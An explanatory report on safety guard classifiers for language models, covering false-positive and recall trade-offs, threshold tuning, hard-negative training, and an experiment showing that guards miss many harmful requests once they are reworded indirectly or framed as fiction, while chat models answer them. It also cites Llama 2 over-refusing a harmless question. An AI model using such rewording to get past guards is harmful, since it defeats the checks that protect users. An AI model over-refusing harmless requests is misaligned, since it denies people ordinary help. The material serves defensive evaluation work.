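# Recall lost on harmful requests when guard classifiers are tuned to flag less

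## Guard classifiers, their two kinds of error, and the ways to make them flag less

A guard classifier, or guard, is a model that runs alongside a large language model and labels text safe or unsafe. Companies use guards to check what goes into and comes out of their chatbots, so that a request for help with a crime can be blocked even if the chatbot would have answered it. Guards can err by flagging harmless requests that look dangerous or by passing harmful requests that look innocent. Developers have several ways to make guards flag fewer harmless requests, but each can also make them miss more harmful ones.

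### From a request to a verdict

A guard can screen the user's request, the model's response, or the whole exchange. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced with NVIDIA, explains that an input guard stops a bad request before the main model has to run, while an output guard is meant to catch harmful answers to innocent-looking requests. Some products use only one of the two, and some guards score both sides in a single call. Framing (the setting in which somebody puts a request, such as fiction or teaching) is probably harder for the input guard to handle, since it has only the request's wording to assess, while the output guard has the answer itself. Output guards can also flag refusals, and OpenAI warns users of its moderation service that this can happen when a refusal discusses the harmful content.

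Most guards produce a score before they produce a verdict. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta trained a small language model that takes a list of harm categories and a conversation as input and writes "safe" or "unsafe" as its first word. The harm score is the probability that the first word is "unsafe". OpenAI's moderation service returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, such as harassment and graphic violence, along with a true-or-false "flagged" verdict. To get a single score from such services, Inan and colleagues took the highest category score.

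The guard flags every item whose harm score is at or above the threshold and passes the rest. *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page in Google's machine-learning course, illustrates this with a spam filter. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter flags both an email that scores 0.51 and one that scores 0.99. At 0.95, it flags only the second. The same threshold can give quite different results on two guards, or on two versions of one guard. OpenAI cautions that developers who set their own thresholds may need to recalibrate them, because the company keeps upgrading the model behind the scores.

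gpt-oss-safeguard, an open guard from OpenAI, works differently. It takes in a written policy together with the text and reasons its way to a conclusion. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with the older kind of classifier, which learns from thousands of labelled examples and never sees the policy behind the labels. To change the policy of an older classifier, a developer has to retrain it. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer edits a document.

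### Counting the errors

Set a guard's verdicts against the true labels and every request falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) are harmful requests that the guard flags, and false negatives (FN), or misses, are harmful requests that it passes. False positives (FP) are harmless requests that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are harmless requests that it passes. The rates that matter come from these counts:

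- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that the guard flags, FP / (FP + TN).
- Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags, TP / (TP + FN).
- The miss rate, also called the false-negative rate, is one minus recall.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful, TP / (TP + FP).

Some evaluators, Artificial Analysis among them, report specificity, which is one minus the FPR.

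An invented example shows how the rates move together. A service receives 10,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, and its developer tries the same guard at two thresholds.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| FPR on the 10,000 harmless requests | 5% | 1% |
| Harmless requests flagged | 500 | 100 |
| Recall on the 100 harmful requests | 90% | 70% |
| Harmful requests caught | 90 | 70 |
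| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 30 |
| Precision | 15% (90 of 590) | 41% (70 of 170) |

With the higher threshold, the classifier flags 400 fewer harmless requests and misses 20 more harmful ones. The recall loss, meaning the recall on harmful items that the developer gives up to lower the FPR, is 20 percentage points, and the miss rate triples. The higher threshold is better only if a miss does less than 20 times as much damage as a false flag, and a service that writes greeting cards could reasonably judge that differently from one that answers chemistry questions.

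Precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful, has meanwhile risen from 15% to 41%, and it is the easiest of these figures to observe in practice. Someone who reviews the flagged requests will see this rise but not the 30 misses, which never reach the review queue, and may well conclude that the guard has improved.

Unlike FPR and recall, precision also depends on the mix of traffic. If the service received 10 harmful requests instead of 100, the same guard at the higher threshold would flag 107 requests and only 7 of them would be harmful, a precision of under 7%. F1, the main figure reported in many guard comparisons, also depends on the mix because it is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. On the invented traffic, raising the threshold increases F1 from 0.26 to 0.52. On a balanced test set of 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests, the same change lowers F1 from 0.92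 to 0.82, so the lower threshold looks better.

A guard's operating point is its FPR and recall at a given threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against FPR for every possible threshold, from the point where the guard flags nothing to the point where it flags everything. A perfect guard would reach 100% recall at an FPR of zero, and the curve for a guard that guesses at random follows the diagonal. The area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC) is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful item above a randomly chosen harmless one, according to the same Google course.

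AUC is a poor measure of a deployed guard because it covers every threshold, including those at which the guard would block a third of ordinary traffic. The part of the ROC curve that matters is the far left, where the FPR is at most a few per cent. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.85 for Qwen3Guard, an open guard from Alibaba's Qwen team, on indirectly worded harmful requests. Yet at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, the guard flagged only 40% of those requests.

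An FPR means little unless one knows which harmless items it was measured on. Anthropic's classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, which holds graduate-level questions. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) compares how often guards block harmful and harmless text. For one text guard, the gap between the two block rates was 87 percentage points on ordinary harmless traffic and 22 on harmless traffic chosen to be hard. For another, the gap fell only from 80 to 71, so the drop caused by harmless text that resembles harmful text varies a great deal between guards.

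### Why guards flag harmless requests

A programmer who asks "How do I kill a Python process?" wants to stop a program that has hung. A guard may flag the question because "kill" appeared mostly in unsafe examples during training, so the word alone raises the harm score. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) test for this in *XSTest* by pairing "kill a Python process" with "kill a person". Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, answered another of their prompts, "Where can I buy a can of coke?", with a lecture about illegal substances. They attribute such refusals to lexical overfitting, an excessive sensitivity to particular words.

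Röttger and colleagues tested chat models, which refuse requests without a separate guard, but Karne cites later work that found the same reliance on keywords in guards. The alarming word is a shortcut, a surface feature that a classifier uses in place of the harm it should detect. A guard that relies on alarming words will flag the Python question, and it is also liable to pass a harmful request that contains none of them.

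### Three ways to flag less

The simplest way to make a guard flag less is to raise its threshold, which needs no training and takes effect at once. The scores and the ROC curve stay the same, but the operating point moves down the curve to the left. The guard would also have flagged at the lower threshold anything it flags at the higher one, so FPR and recall can only fall or stay the same. Qwen3Guard has a coarse version of this control. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the guard sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe, and the developer decides whether controversial text counts as unsafe ("strict" mode) or safe ("loose" mode).

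A developer can instead retrain the guard on hard negatives, harmless examples that resemble harmful ones in words, topic or style. To train the guard described in *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write harmless prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones, and others that discuss sensitive but safe topics. The Qwen team paired safe and unsafe prompts of similar structure so that the guard would not learn to treat an innocent verb as a sign of harm. Hard negatives can also go into the guard's instructions, without retraining. Inan and colleagues used them there as the safe examples when they adapted Llama Guard to a new policy.

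Retraining changes the scores and so produces a new ROC curve. If the new curve lies above the old one, the FPR can fall without lowering recall. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives an encouraging example. For an earlier version of its moderation model, OpenAI filled sentence templates with either a demographic group, which made the sentence hateful, or a random object such as a blanket, which made it safe. With 69,000 of these synthetic examples added, the average area under the precision-recall curve for hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551. However, that training set included matched hateful and safe examples. Hard negatives alone can lower recall by training a guard to give less weight to features they share with harmful requests.

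The balance of the training data matters even without look-alikes. The Qwen team found that doubling the proportion of safe examples, starting from an equal mix, made the guard more permissive and moved some borderline test items from unsafe to safe. (Their later description of the "strict" and "loose" training mixes has the proportions the other way round, apparently by a slip.)

The remaining option is to exempt certain uses in the policy or in the labels. Artificial Analysis's policy for gpt-oss-safeguard treats a "benign mention" as safe, meaning a sensitive topic raised for education, news, fiction, prevention, defence or general discussion, "without seeking to enable harm". OpenAI's moderation categories exclude sex education and wellness from sexual content. If a guard takes its policy at run time, an exemption applies as soon as the developer writes it, but with the older kind of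 guard, annotators have to label the exempt examples safe before training. Policies can also be tightened, and OpenAI says it often launches new models under stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks in production.

Under the proviso about enabling harm, a request for working instructions is unsafe whatever story surrounds it. A guard that overlooks the proviso may still pass the request because it mentions a novel or a classroom. An exemption also makes recall harder to interpret, because it moves the line between harmful and harmless. If the test labels follow the new policy, the exempted items no longer count as harmful, so measured recall can hold steady while more text gets through.

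Authors use "loose" in opposite senses. Karne writes of "loosening the threshold" for a change that moves the FPR from 0.1% up to 10%, which means lowering the threshold so that the classifier flags more. Qwen3Guard's "loose" mode flags less. "Raising" and "lowering" the threshold are unambiguous as long as a higher score means more harm. When an author uses another word, the reader can tell which change is meant by checking whether the FPR rises or falls.

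### The prompts behind the numbers

Five collections of prompts recur in research on guards. XSTest has 250 safe prompts of ten types and 200 unsafe counterparts, which Röttger and colleagues made by changing the wording as little as possible. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to rewrite harmful prompts into 80,000 harmless ones that chat models are likely to refuse. It also singled out about 1,000 especially hard ones and added 600 toxic prompts as a check. XSTest and OR-Bench are the usual over-refusal benchmarks, which test models on harmless prompts that look harmful. WildGuardTest, from Rao and colleagues, has 1,725 direct and adversarial prompts paired with responses and labeled by human annotators. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak as training data, with 262,000 synthetic pairs of prompts and responses that include direct and adversarial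 versions of both harmful requests and harmless look-alikes. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected about a million real conversations with ChatGPT by offering free access to people who agreed to share their chats.

WildChat is the closest of the five to ordinary traffic, so Karne set each guard's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 benign WildChat prompts. Zhao and colleagues found that at least one of two toxicity classifiers flagged 10.46% of WildChat's user turns, so the restriction to benign prompts matters. The period matters too, because a later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) excludes everything from September 2024 onwards because of huge spikes in activity that did not look like conversation.

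OR-Bench has a gap in its coverage of fiction and teaching. Cui and colleagues told their rewriting model not to use a fictional or theoretical style, because it kept turning harmful prompts into scenes from films and games. A guard's FPR on OR-Bench is therefore weak evidence of how often the guard blocks harmless fiction.

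## What theory predicts about the loss of recall

If a guard's scores stay fixed, raising its threshold can never increase recall. Retraining the guard changes its scores, so recall can rise or fall, and no theorem determines which.

### Moving the threshold while the scores stay fixed

If s(x) is the harm score of a text x, raising the threshold from t to u removes the flag from texts with t ≤ s(x) < u and adds no new flags. The recall lost is therefore the share of harmful texts that score in that band, which can be zero but not negative.

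When the threshold rises slightly, the recall lost per point of FPR saved equals the slope of the ROC curve at that threshold, which is the density of harmful scores there divided by the density of harmless ones. The curve is usually steepest where the FPR is lowest, so removing each false flag loses more recall as fewer of them remain.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on hypothesis testing, also limits the recall any guard can reach at a given FPR. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (Rigollet and Tong, 2011) states it in a form that applies to classifiers. Let L(x) be the likelihood ratio of a text x, meaning its probability among harmful requests divided by its probability among harmless ones. If the FPR can be at most α, recall is highest under a rule that flags a text when L(x) is above some cutoff k and passes it when L(x) is below k. The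 rule flags texts exactly at k at random, just often enough to bring the FPR to α.

Suppose another rule has the same FPR as the best rule, but passes some texts that the best rule flags and flags some that it passes. L is at least k for the first group, so passing those texts loses at least k points of recall for each point of FPR it removes. L is at most k for the second group, so flagging those texts gains at most k points of recall for each point of FPR it adds. The FPR removed equals the FPR added, so the other rule's recall cannot be higher than the best rule's.

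So even an ideal guard loses recall when its FPR is lowered, unless its recall was already 100%. Real guards fall short of the ideal because nobody knows the true ratio L(x), as Rigollet and Tong point out. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) treats this ratio as a target for text classifiers to approximate. Retraining could lower a guard's FPR without reducing recall, but only to the extent that the guard's own curve falls below the best possible one.

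A developer sets the threshold on a sample, and *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) warns that a classifier held to α on the sample can easily exceed α on new data. For a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts, the standard error of that rate is about 0.1 percentage points with 10,000 prompts and about 0.6 with 250, the number of safe prompts in XSTest. The developer can also choose which error to cap. Rigollet and Tong use the example of cancer diagnosis, where missing a malignant tumour is far worse than flagging a benign one. By that reasoning, a guard against the gravest harms should have its miss rate capped and its FPR left uncapped.

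### Why retraining has no fixed sign

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that adding correctly labeled training examples can make a model worse, even in noiseless linear regression. The paper's model has more weights than the data can determine, so many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, and the fitting procedure picks the one with the smallest weights.

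Suppose the original data leave two weights undetermined and their true values are 4 and 0 (the numbers are invented, but the set-up is theirs). The procedure chooses the smallest weights that fit the data, so it sets both to 0. The first is then off by 4 and the second is right. Now add one example in which both features equal 1 and the correct answer is 4. The smallest weights that fit it are 2 and 2, so both weights are now off by 2. If the second feature's variance in real inputs is more than three times the first's, the total error goes up.

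Their general result gives the improvement from the extra data as vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv, where v is the part of the true weights that the extra data newly determine, w is the part that remains undetermined, and Σ is the covariance of the inputs. The first term is never negative, but the second can be negative and large enough to outweigh it, in which case the extra data increase the error. This cannot happen when the data determine every weight, and in their image-classification experiments the damage from augmentation shrank as the training set grew. These results concern overall error, not recall on harmful requests, so they apply to guards only loosely, but they do show that correct labels alone don't guarantee that extra data will help.

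Retraining can make both error rates worse. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents to resist attacks, describes defences that learn to detect trigger words instead of the threat itself, which lowers recall and raises the false positive rate.

### How a style becomes evidence of safety

Hard negatives carry a more specific risk because they tend to share a style as well as a label. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill et al., 2021) models what happens when a data collector favours one combination of feature and label. To apply this model to a guard, suppose that half of all fictional requests are harmful, so that fiction is not evidence of either label. A collector discards each harmful fictional request with probability r and draws again. The share of safe requests among the remaining fictional ones is 1/(2 − r), which is 50% when r is 0 and 91% when r is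 0.9. Collecting more data in the same way does not change this share. A set of fictional hard negatives is the extreme case, r = 1, in which every fictional request is safe.

Karne proposes, as a rule for guards, that any style appearing under only one label becomes a shortcut. Karne bases this on an experiment in which look-alikes under only one label removed most of a guard's recall on indirectly worded requests.

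In an invented example, a guard learns from 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 safe rows. The developer weights the two classes equally throughout, so the odds of harm start at 1. To score a request, the guard multiplies these odds by two likelihood ratios, one for the content and one for the framing, and it flags the request if the result is 1 or more. Fictional framing occurs in 30% of the unsafe rows and 5% of the safe ones, so its ratio is 6. The guard receives two requests framed as fiction, a harmful one with a content ratio of 1.5 and a harmless one with a content ratio of 0.2.

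| Training data | Framing in unsafe rows | Framing in safe rows | Framing ratio | Odds for the harmful request | Odds for the harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rows | 30% | 5% | 6 | 9 (flagged) | 1.2 (flagged) |
| With 1,000 hard negatives, all in the framing | 30% | 52.5% | 0.57 | 0.86 (missed) | 0.11 (passed) |
| With 1,000 harmful rows in the framing as well | 65% | 52.5% | 1.24 | 1.86 (flagged) | 0.25 (passed) |

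Training on hard negatives stops the classifier from flagging benign requests with the same framing, but it also makes the classifier miss a harmful request with that framing, even though the request's content hasn't changed. Once the training data also includes harmful examples with that framing, the framing is a weak predictor of harm, and the classifier's decision depends on the content.

One-sided hard negatives reduce recall only when there are so many that the framing becomes evidence of safety. In this example, 11 hard negatives are enough to get the harmless request through, and the harmful one stays flagged until there are more than 727. Between those numbers, the guard classifies both requests correctly without any extra harmful rows.

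Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.5 would solve only part of the problem. With the 1,000 hard negatives in place, the guard would sort these two requests correctly, because a change in the framing ratio multiplies both odds by the same number and preserves their order. But it would also flag unframed requests on weaker evidence from their content. Fiction is now so common among the safe rows that its absence counts as evidence of harm, and the framing ratio for an unframed request has risen from 0.74 to 1.47. At a threshold of 0.5, the guard would flag any unframed request with a content ratio of about 0.34 or more. Before the hard negatives were added, with the threshold at 1, the content ratio had to reach about 1.36.

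### Where real networks differ

The example assumes that framing and content contribute independently, but in a real network they may interact. A network can learn to distinguish a story that needs a tense scene from one that needs a working procedure, and may therefore keep recall that the simple guard would lose.

A network's reliance on a feature also depends on how easy the feature is to learn, not only on its frequency. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) used data with a core feature that predicted the label 90% of the time and a less reliable feature that was easier to learn, for instance because the object carrying it covered more pixels. When the difference in ease was large enough, networks preferred the less reliable feature. Greater depth and nonlinear units both strengthened this preference. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) links ease to speed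 of learning by measuring how closely a feature aligns with the patterns a network fits first. Framing is plausibly an easy feature, since it can run through a whole prompt while the harmful aim takes up one clause. A guard might therefore rely on framing more than the ratios in the table warrant.

Language models pick up such biases from single words. Gardner and colleagues tested trained models on single-word inputs. In a model trained on SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, words that the training data tied to a label raised that label's probability by 8 to 15 percentage points compared with words that had no such tie. On a much smaller dataset, the effect was about 2 points. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) uses the same idea to repair a guard that detects prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack a model). It feeds the guard every token in its vocabulary, one at a time.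 No single token is an attack, so when the guard flags one, it must be relying on a shortcut. The method then generates harmless training examples around the flagged tokens, which keeps the number of new examples small, at 1,000 on top of about 77,000.

The invented guard also counts all its rows from scratch, whereas developers usually fine-tune a guard that has already learned from many framed attacks. How much a thousand new rows change such a guard depends on the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, and whether the old data stay in the training mix. The table therefore can't be used to forecast the result for any particular guard.

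Balancing one framing may leave other shortcuts in place. *When More is Less* (2023) examines medical models trained on data from two hospitals. Adding the second hospital's data could hurt performance because disease rates differed between the hospitals, so a model could use signs of the hospital to predict disease. Balancing the disease rates often but not always helped. Hard negatives written by a single language model pose a similar risk, because the classifier can learn to treat that model's phrasing as a sign of safety, whatever the framing.

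A dataset can also be balanced too much. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues that too little balancing leaves spurious correlations and too much removes real signal. If attackers on some service use fiction six times as often as other users, the original ratio of 6 was right for that service, and a guard that treats fiction as neutral ignores useful evidence, but if the ratio came from a training set full of role-play attacks, it was already wrong before balancing.

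### Counterfactual examples

Researchers tried putting both labels in the same style, a method called counterfactual data augmentation, well before anyone did it for guards. An annotator edits an item as little as possible so that its label flips, and the model then trains on both versions. A typical set of hard negatives includes only the harmless half of each pair. OR-Bench's harmless prompts, for example, were rewritten from harmful ones, but a developer who trains only on the rewrites leaves out the harmful originals.

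Gardner and colleagues worked out when edited examples remove a feature's false association with a label. The workable condition is that edits involving the feature flip the label about half the time. This result relies on strong independence assumptions, which they concede no human editor could meet. In edited yes-or-no questions, the label flipped at a median rate of 43% per word, and most of the word biases disappeared. Every edit to a set of film reviews flipped the label, and the biases changed little. For a guard, this suggests rewriting prompts into a fictional framing so that about half remain harmful.

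The edits also need variety. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, analyse a linear model with some features that are genuinely related to the label and others that correlate with it only by accident. The model learns to ignore the accidental features if the edits change all the genuine ones, but it can't distinguish any genuine features left unedited from the accidental ones. In their set-up, augmentation does worse than no augmentation when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the genuine signal (measured by the squared length of its mean vector). Their tests on sentence pairs support this. A model trained on edits that inserted words scored 79% on test items made the same way, but 55% on items made by negation, where a model trained on unedited data scored 69%.

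Hate-speech research shows which way the errors go. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, found that edited data lowered scores on test items from the training source and raised them on items from elsewhere. For sexism, macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) fell from 0.84 to 0.81 on the first kind and rose from 0.56 to 0.66 on the second. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, then separated the two kinds of error, using tweets that contain gender or identity words and HateCheck, a suite of short test cases for hate-speech detectors. These are their results for BERT, a small language model:

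| Task and test set | FPR, original data | FPR, with edited data | Miss rate, original data | Miss rate, with edited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, tweets | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Sexism, tweets | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |

In three of the four rows, misses fell and false flags rose, the opposite of what hard negatives did in the invented example. In the sexism data, this happened because annotators had edited sexist posts into non-sexist ones but never the reverse, and 79% of the edits changed gendered words, as when "Females should not commentate on sport" became "AI should not commentate on sport". The new safe rows therefore tended to lack gendered words, so those words became stronger evidence of sexism. In the invented example, all the added safe rows contained the feature,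 so the same arithmetic had the opposite effect. In the remaining row, both error rates fell. More than half of the hate-speech edits had changed emotional words, and the researchers suggest that this helped the model recognise warm remarks about minorities.

An older study supports the point about dose. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) studied a classifier that scored "I am a gay man" as toxic because "gay" was six times as frequent in toxic comments as in comments overall. They added 4,620 non-toxic Wikipedia passages to about 128,000 comments, just enough that texts containing each over-represented term were toxic as often as texts of the same length overall. AUC fell from 0.960 to 0.959 on ordinary comments and rose from 0.952 to 0.960 on test sentences built around identity words. Adding only non-toxic text did no obvious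 damage here, although AUC can hide a loss at a single threshold.

*Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti, 2020), a student project on a similar problem, rebalanced its data much more heavily, from 8% toxic comments to 50%. For its logistic regression, the reported FPR on comments that mention an identity rose from 3% to 10%, and misses fell from 8% to 5%. (The figures for misses appear to be shares of all such comments, not of the toxic ones.) Such a large shift in class balance acts much like a lower threshold, so the result is weak evidence about identity words themselves.

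Even training on contrasting harmful and harmless examples may not help a guard with new kinds of text. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) trained BERT on HateCheck's hateful and non-hateful cases while holding out some types. Accuracy improved on held-out types that resembled ones in the training data, such as a different use of negation, but not when they held out a whole family of cases. F1 on ordinary tweets fell. Similarly, a guard that has learned to separate harmful from harmless fiction may be no better at judging requests with a professional framing.

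### Texts that could come from either kind of sender

Better training data cannot help a guard distinguish harmful from harmless requests when their text is identical. If a novelist and an attacker send the same words, a guard that reads only the request gives both the same score, so a fixed cutoff either flags both or passes both. The guard can flag that text at random some of the time, as the Neyman–Pearson rule does at the cutoff, but it then flags attackers and novelists at the same rate.

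The ceiling on recall, which retraining cannot raise, is easy to compute in a simple case. Suppose 20% of harmful requests share their wording with 3% of harmless ones, the ratio of harmful to harmless requests is the same for every shared text, and a guard separates everything else perfectly. With an FPR of zero, recall cannot exceed 80%. If the developer allows an FPR of 1%, the guard can flag a third of the shared texts, and recall reaches about 87%. Full recall requires an FPR of 3%.

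How often this limit applies depends on the policy. It applies when the label depends on who is asking or why, as it may for a question about how a poison acts on the body. If the policy counts any request for working instructions as unsafe, the text can be enough to determine the label.

A guard can also abstain. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) studies rules that set two cutoffs on the likelihood ratio and abstain between them, to keep both error rates within limits on the cases they decide. If a rule without abstentions could meet both limits, the two cutoffs coincide and every case is decided. Otherwise, someone has to handle the undecided texts using information beyond the texts themselves.

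That extra information could be the model's response, the user's record or the earlier conversation. Once it is included, the likelihood ratio can differ between two senders who wrote the same words. Extra information never makes an ideal rule worse, because the rule can ignore whatever doesn't help. Reichert and colleagues cite earlier work on abusive language that found the author's profile and the post being replied to were key to better classification. For a guard, the response is often the most useful addition, because the same request can lead to a scene in which a character mixes a poison or to a usable recipe for one. Some deployed guards now take the whole exchange as input.

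## How well guards catch harmful requests in fictional, educational or professional framing

Guards miss many harmful requests that are worded indirectly or sound respectable, even before a developer tunes them to flag less. Karne measured this by changing only how directly each request states its aim. Directness overlaps with framing but differs from it, since a request framed as fiction can still be blunt. There are fewer figures for particular framings, and most rest on weaker evidence.

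### One request at three levels of directness

Karne took harmful requests from three public test sets (Aegis 2.0, HarmBench and StrongREJECT) and compiled three versions of each, which differ in how openly they state the aim. The indirect version only implies the aim, the direct version states it in neutral words, and the blunt version spells out the harm or the intent. Karne used the original text as the version it already fitted and had a language model write the other two. Only 14 originals were indirect, so the model wrote almost all the indirect versions.

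Two language-model judges, one of them the same model that did the rewriting, scored each version's directness from 1 to 10 and checked that an answer to it would also satisfy the original request. Karne accepted a set of three only if both judges confirmed the intent and the average score rose by at least two points from each level to the next. The three levels in the accepted sets have average directness scores of 3.3, 6.2 and 9.1. Karne started with 714 requests and ended with 647. The rewriting model refused to handle 29 of the dropped requests, mostly on biological topics, so the test under-represents one of the most serious kinds of harm.

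Two human annotators checked 100 sets in shuffled order. They judged that all three versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of the sets, and they picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. Their rankings matched the full intended order in only 38% and 33% of the sets, compared with 17% expected from guessing. The distinction between indirect wording and the other two levels is therefore well supported, but the one between direct and blunt wording is weakly supported.

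### Recall by wording

Karne ran four text guards on all 647 requests at each level, with each guard's threshold fixed at a 1% FPR on benign WildChat prompts. To find out which requests would have led to harm, Karne sent each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, a chat model from Google, and counted a request as answered if at least one response gave the harmful help. The model answered 340 requests when they were worded indirectly, 71 when they were worded directly and 12 when they were worded bluntly.

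| Guard | Flagged, indirect | Flagged, direct | Flagged, blunt | Recall on the 307 indirect requests the model refused | Recall on the 340 it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 63% | 55% |

All four guards flagged more requests as the wording grew blunter. gpt-oss-safeguard's rate varied least, but it missed about a quarter of the blunt requests. Its scores cluster so closely around 1 that rounding errors change some verdicts, and between 17% and 25% of requests changed verdict from one run to the next. Karne used the majority verdict from three runs, but gpt-oss-safeguard's lead over WildGuard is still less certain than it appears in the table.

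The choice of threshold is only part of the explanation. Measured against the WildChat prompts, Llama Guard 3's AUC fell from 0.99 on blunt requests to 0.70 on indirect ones, so it was much worse at ranking indirect harmful requests above harmless text. WildGuard still ranked the indirect requests well, with an AUC of 0.96, but flagged barely half of them.

The indirect versions are also the longest, with a median of 46 tokens (word pieces), compared with 20 for the direct versions and 32 for the blunt ones. Length alone can't explain the pattern, because the guards flagged the blunt versions more often than the shorter direct ones.

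Karne also tested three monitors that use the chat model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. They flagged 43% to 45% of the indirect requests, but only 21% to 24% of those the model answered, a lower share than three of the four text guards caught.

### Requests that the model would answer

When a guard misses a harmful request, the miss does no immediate harm if the chat model refuses the request. Karne therefore gives most weight to recall on the requests that the model answers, and every guard had lower recall on those than on the refused ones. When requests were worded indirectly, Llama Guard 3 caught refused requests 6.4 times as often as answered ones. For gpt-oss-safeguard the ratio was only 1.1, a difference that could be due to chance, but it was 2.0 when requests were worded directly.

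Gemma refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them in a softer version. Llama Guard 3 let 321 of them through in a version that Gemma answered, Qwen3Guard 245, WildGuard 177 and gpt-oss-safeguard 153. Qwen3Guard's "strict" mode did worse, letting 290 through, because its threshold had to rise to keep the false positive rate on WildChat at 1%. Pairing monitors so that either one could flag a request did not beat the best single monitor when the pair together flagged at most 1% of WildChat prompts.

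Karne tested whether the softened requests still drew harmful answers or had become mild enough that the model was right to answer them. Two automated graders compared the answers with the original request, and for 297 of the 344 requests, both rated at least one answer harmful. The human annotators, who saw only the original request and the answer, judged 198 of 198 and 194 of 200 sampled answers to be usable help with that request.

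Another possibility is that the model answers the less serious requests and the guards mainly catch the more serious ones. When Karne split the requests into eight categories of harm and pooled the four guards, recall in every category was still higher on refused requests than on answered ones, at 1.13 to 1.88 times the rate. For individual guards, recall was higher on answered requests in four of the 32 combinations of guard and category.

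*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) uses 41,944 pairs of prompts and responses from seven small open models. At least 93% of the responses to prompts labelled malicious were safe, and only 8.5% of the prompts drew a harmful response from any model. Similarly, Gemma answered 9.3% of Karne's requests in their original wording. A guard can therefore score high recall on such a test set mainly by catching requests that the chat model would have refused.

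However, models differ in which harmful requests they answer. Of the prompts that made at least one of the seven models respond harmfully, only 3.5% made all seven do so. Karne's second chat model, Qwen3-32B, answered 482 of the indirect requests, while Gemma answered 340. The best guard let through 195 of the 470 requests that Qwen refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly. Recall on answered requests therefore depends on both the guard and the chat model. A company that puts one guard in front of several models, or uses flags to find abusive accounts, still has reason to track recall on all harmful requests.

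Labeling errors may account for some of the misses on requests from Aegis 2.0, which make up about 30% of Karne's requests. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that many of its guard's apparent misses on Aegis 2.0 were short fragments of conversation that annotators had marked unsafe because of the surrounding dialogue. Qwen3Guard caught 14% of the answered indirect requests from Aegis, but its recall was also poor on those from HarmBench (40%) and StrongREJECT (27%).

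### Changing the directness inside a guard

These results show that guards' verdicts change with wording, but rewriting a request changes many things at once. Karne therefore tested Qwen3Guard using steering, which changes the guard's activations but not the text.

For half of the requests, Karne computed the average difference between the guard's activations on the blunt and indirect versions, which gives a direction that represents directness. Karne then added some amount of this direction to the guard's activations on the indirect requests from the other half that the chat model had answered. A full step is the average distance between an indirect request and its blunt version.

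| Direction added | No step | Half step | Full step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directness, from harmful requests | 26% flagged | 91% | 100% |
| The same, with the harm component removed | 26% | 57% | 85% |
| Directness, from harmless requests | 26% | 70% | 96% |
| Random direction of the same size | 26% | 28% | 26% |

Pushing the activations towards bluntness made the guard flag every one of these requests, although their text had not changed. Pushing them in the random direction did almost nothing, so the effect doesn't come from disturbing the guard in general. To check whether the push towards bluntness worked by also adding harm, Karne removed the part of the shift that lies along the guard's harm direction (the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts). Most of the effect at a full step remained.

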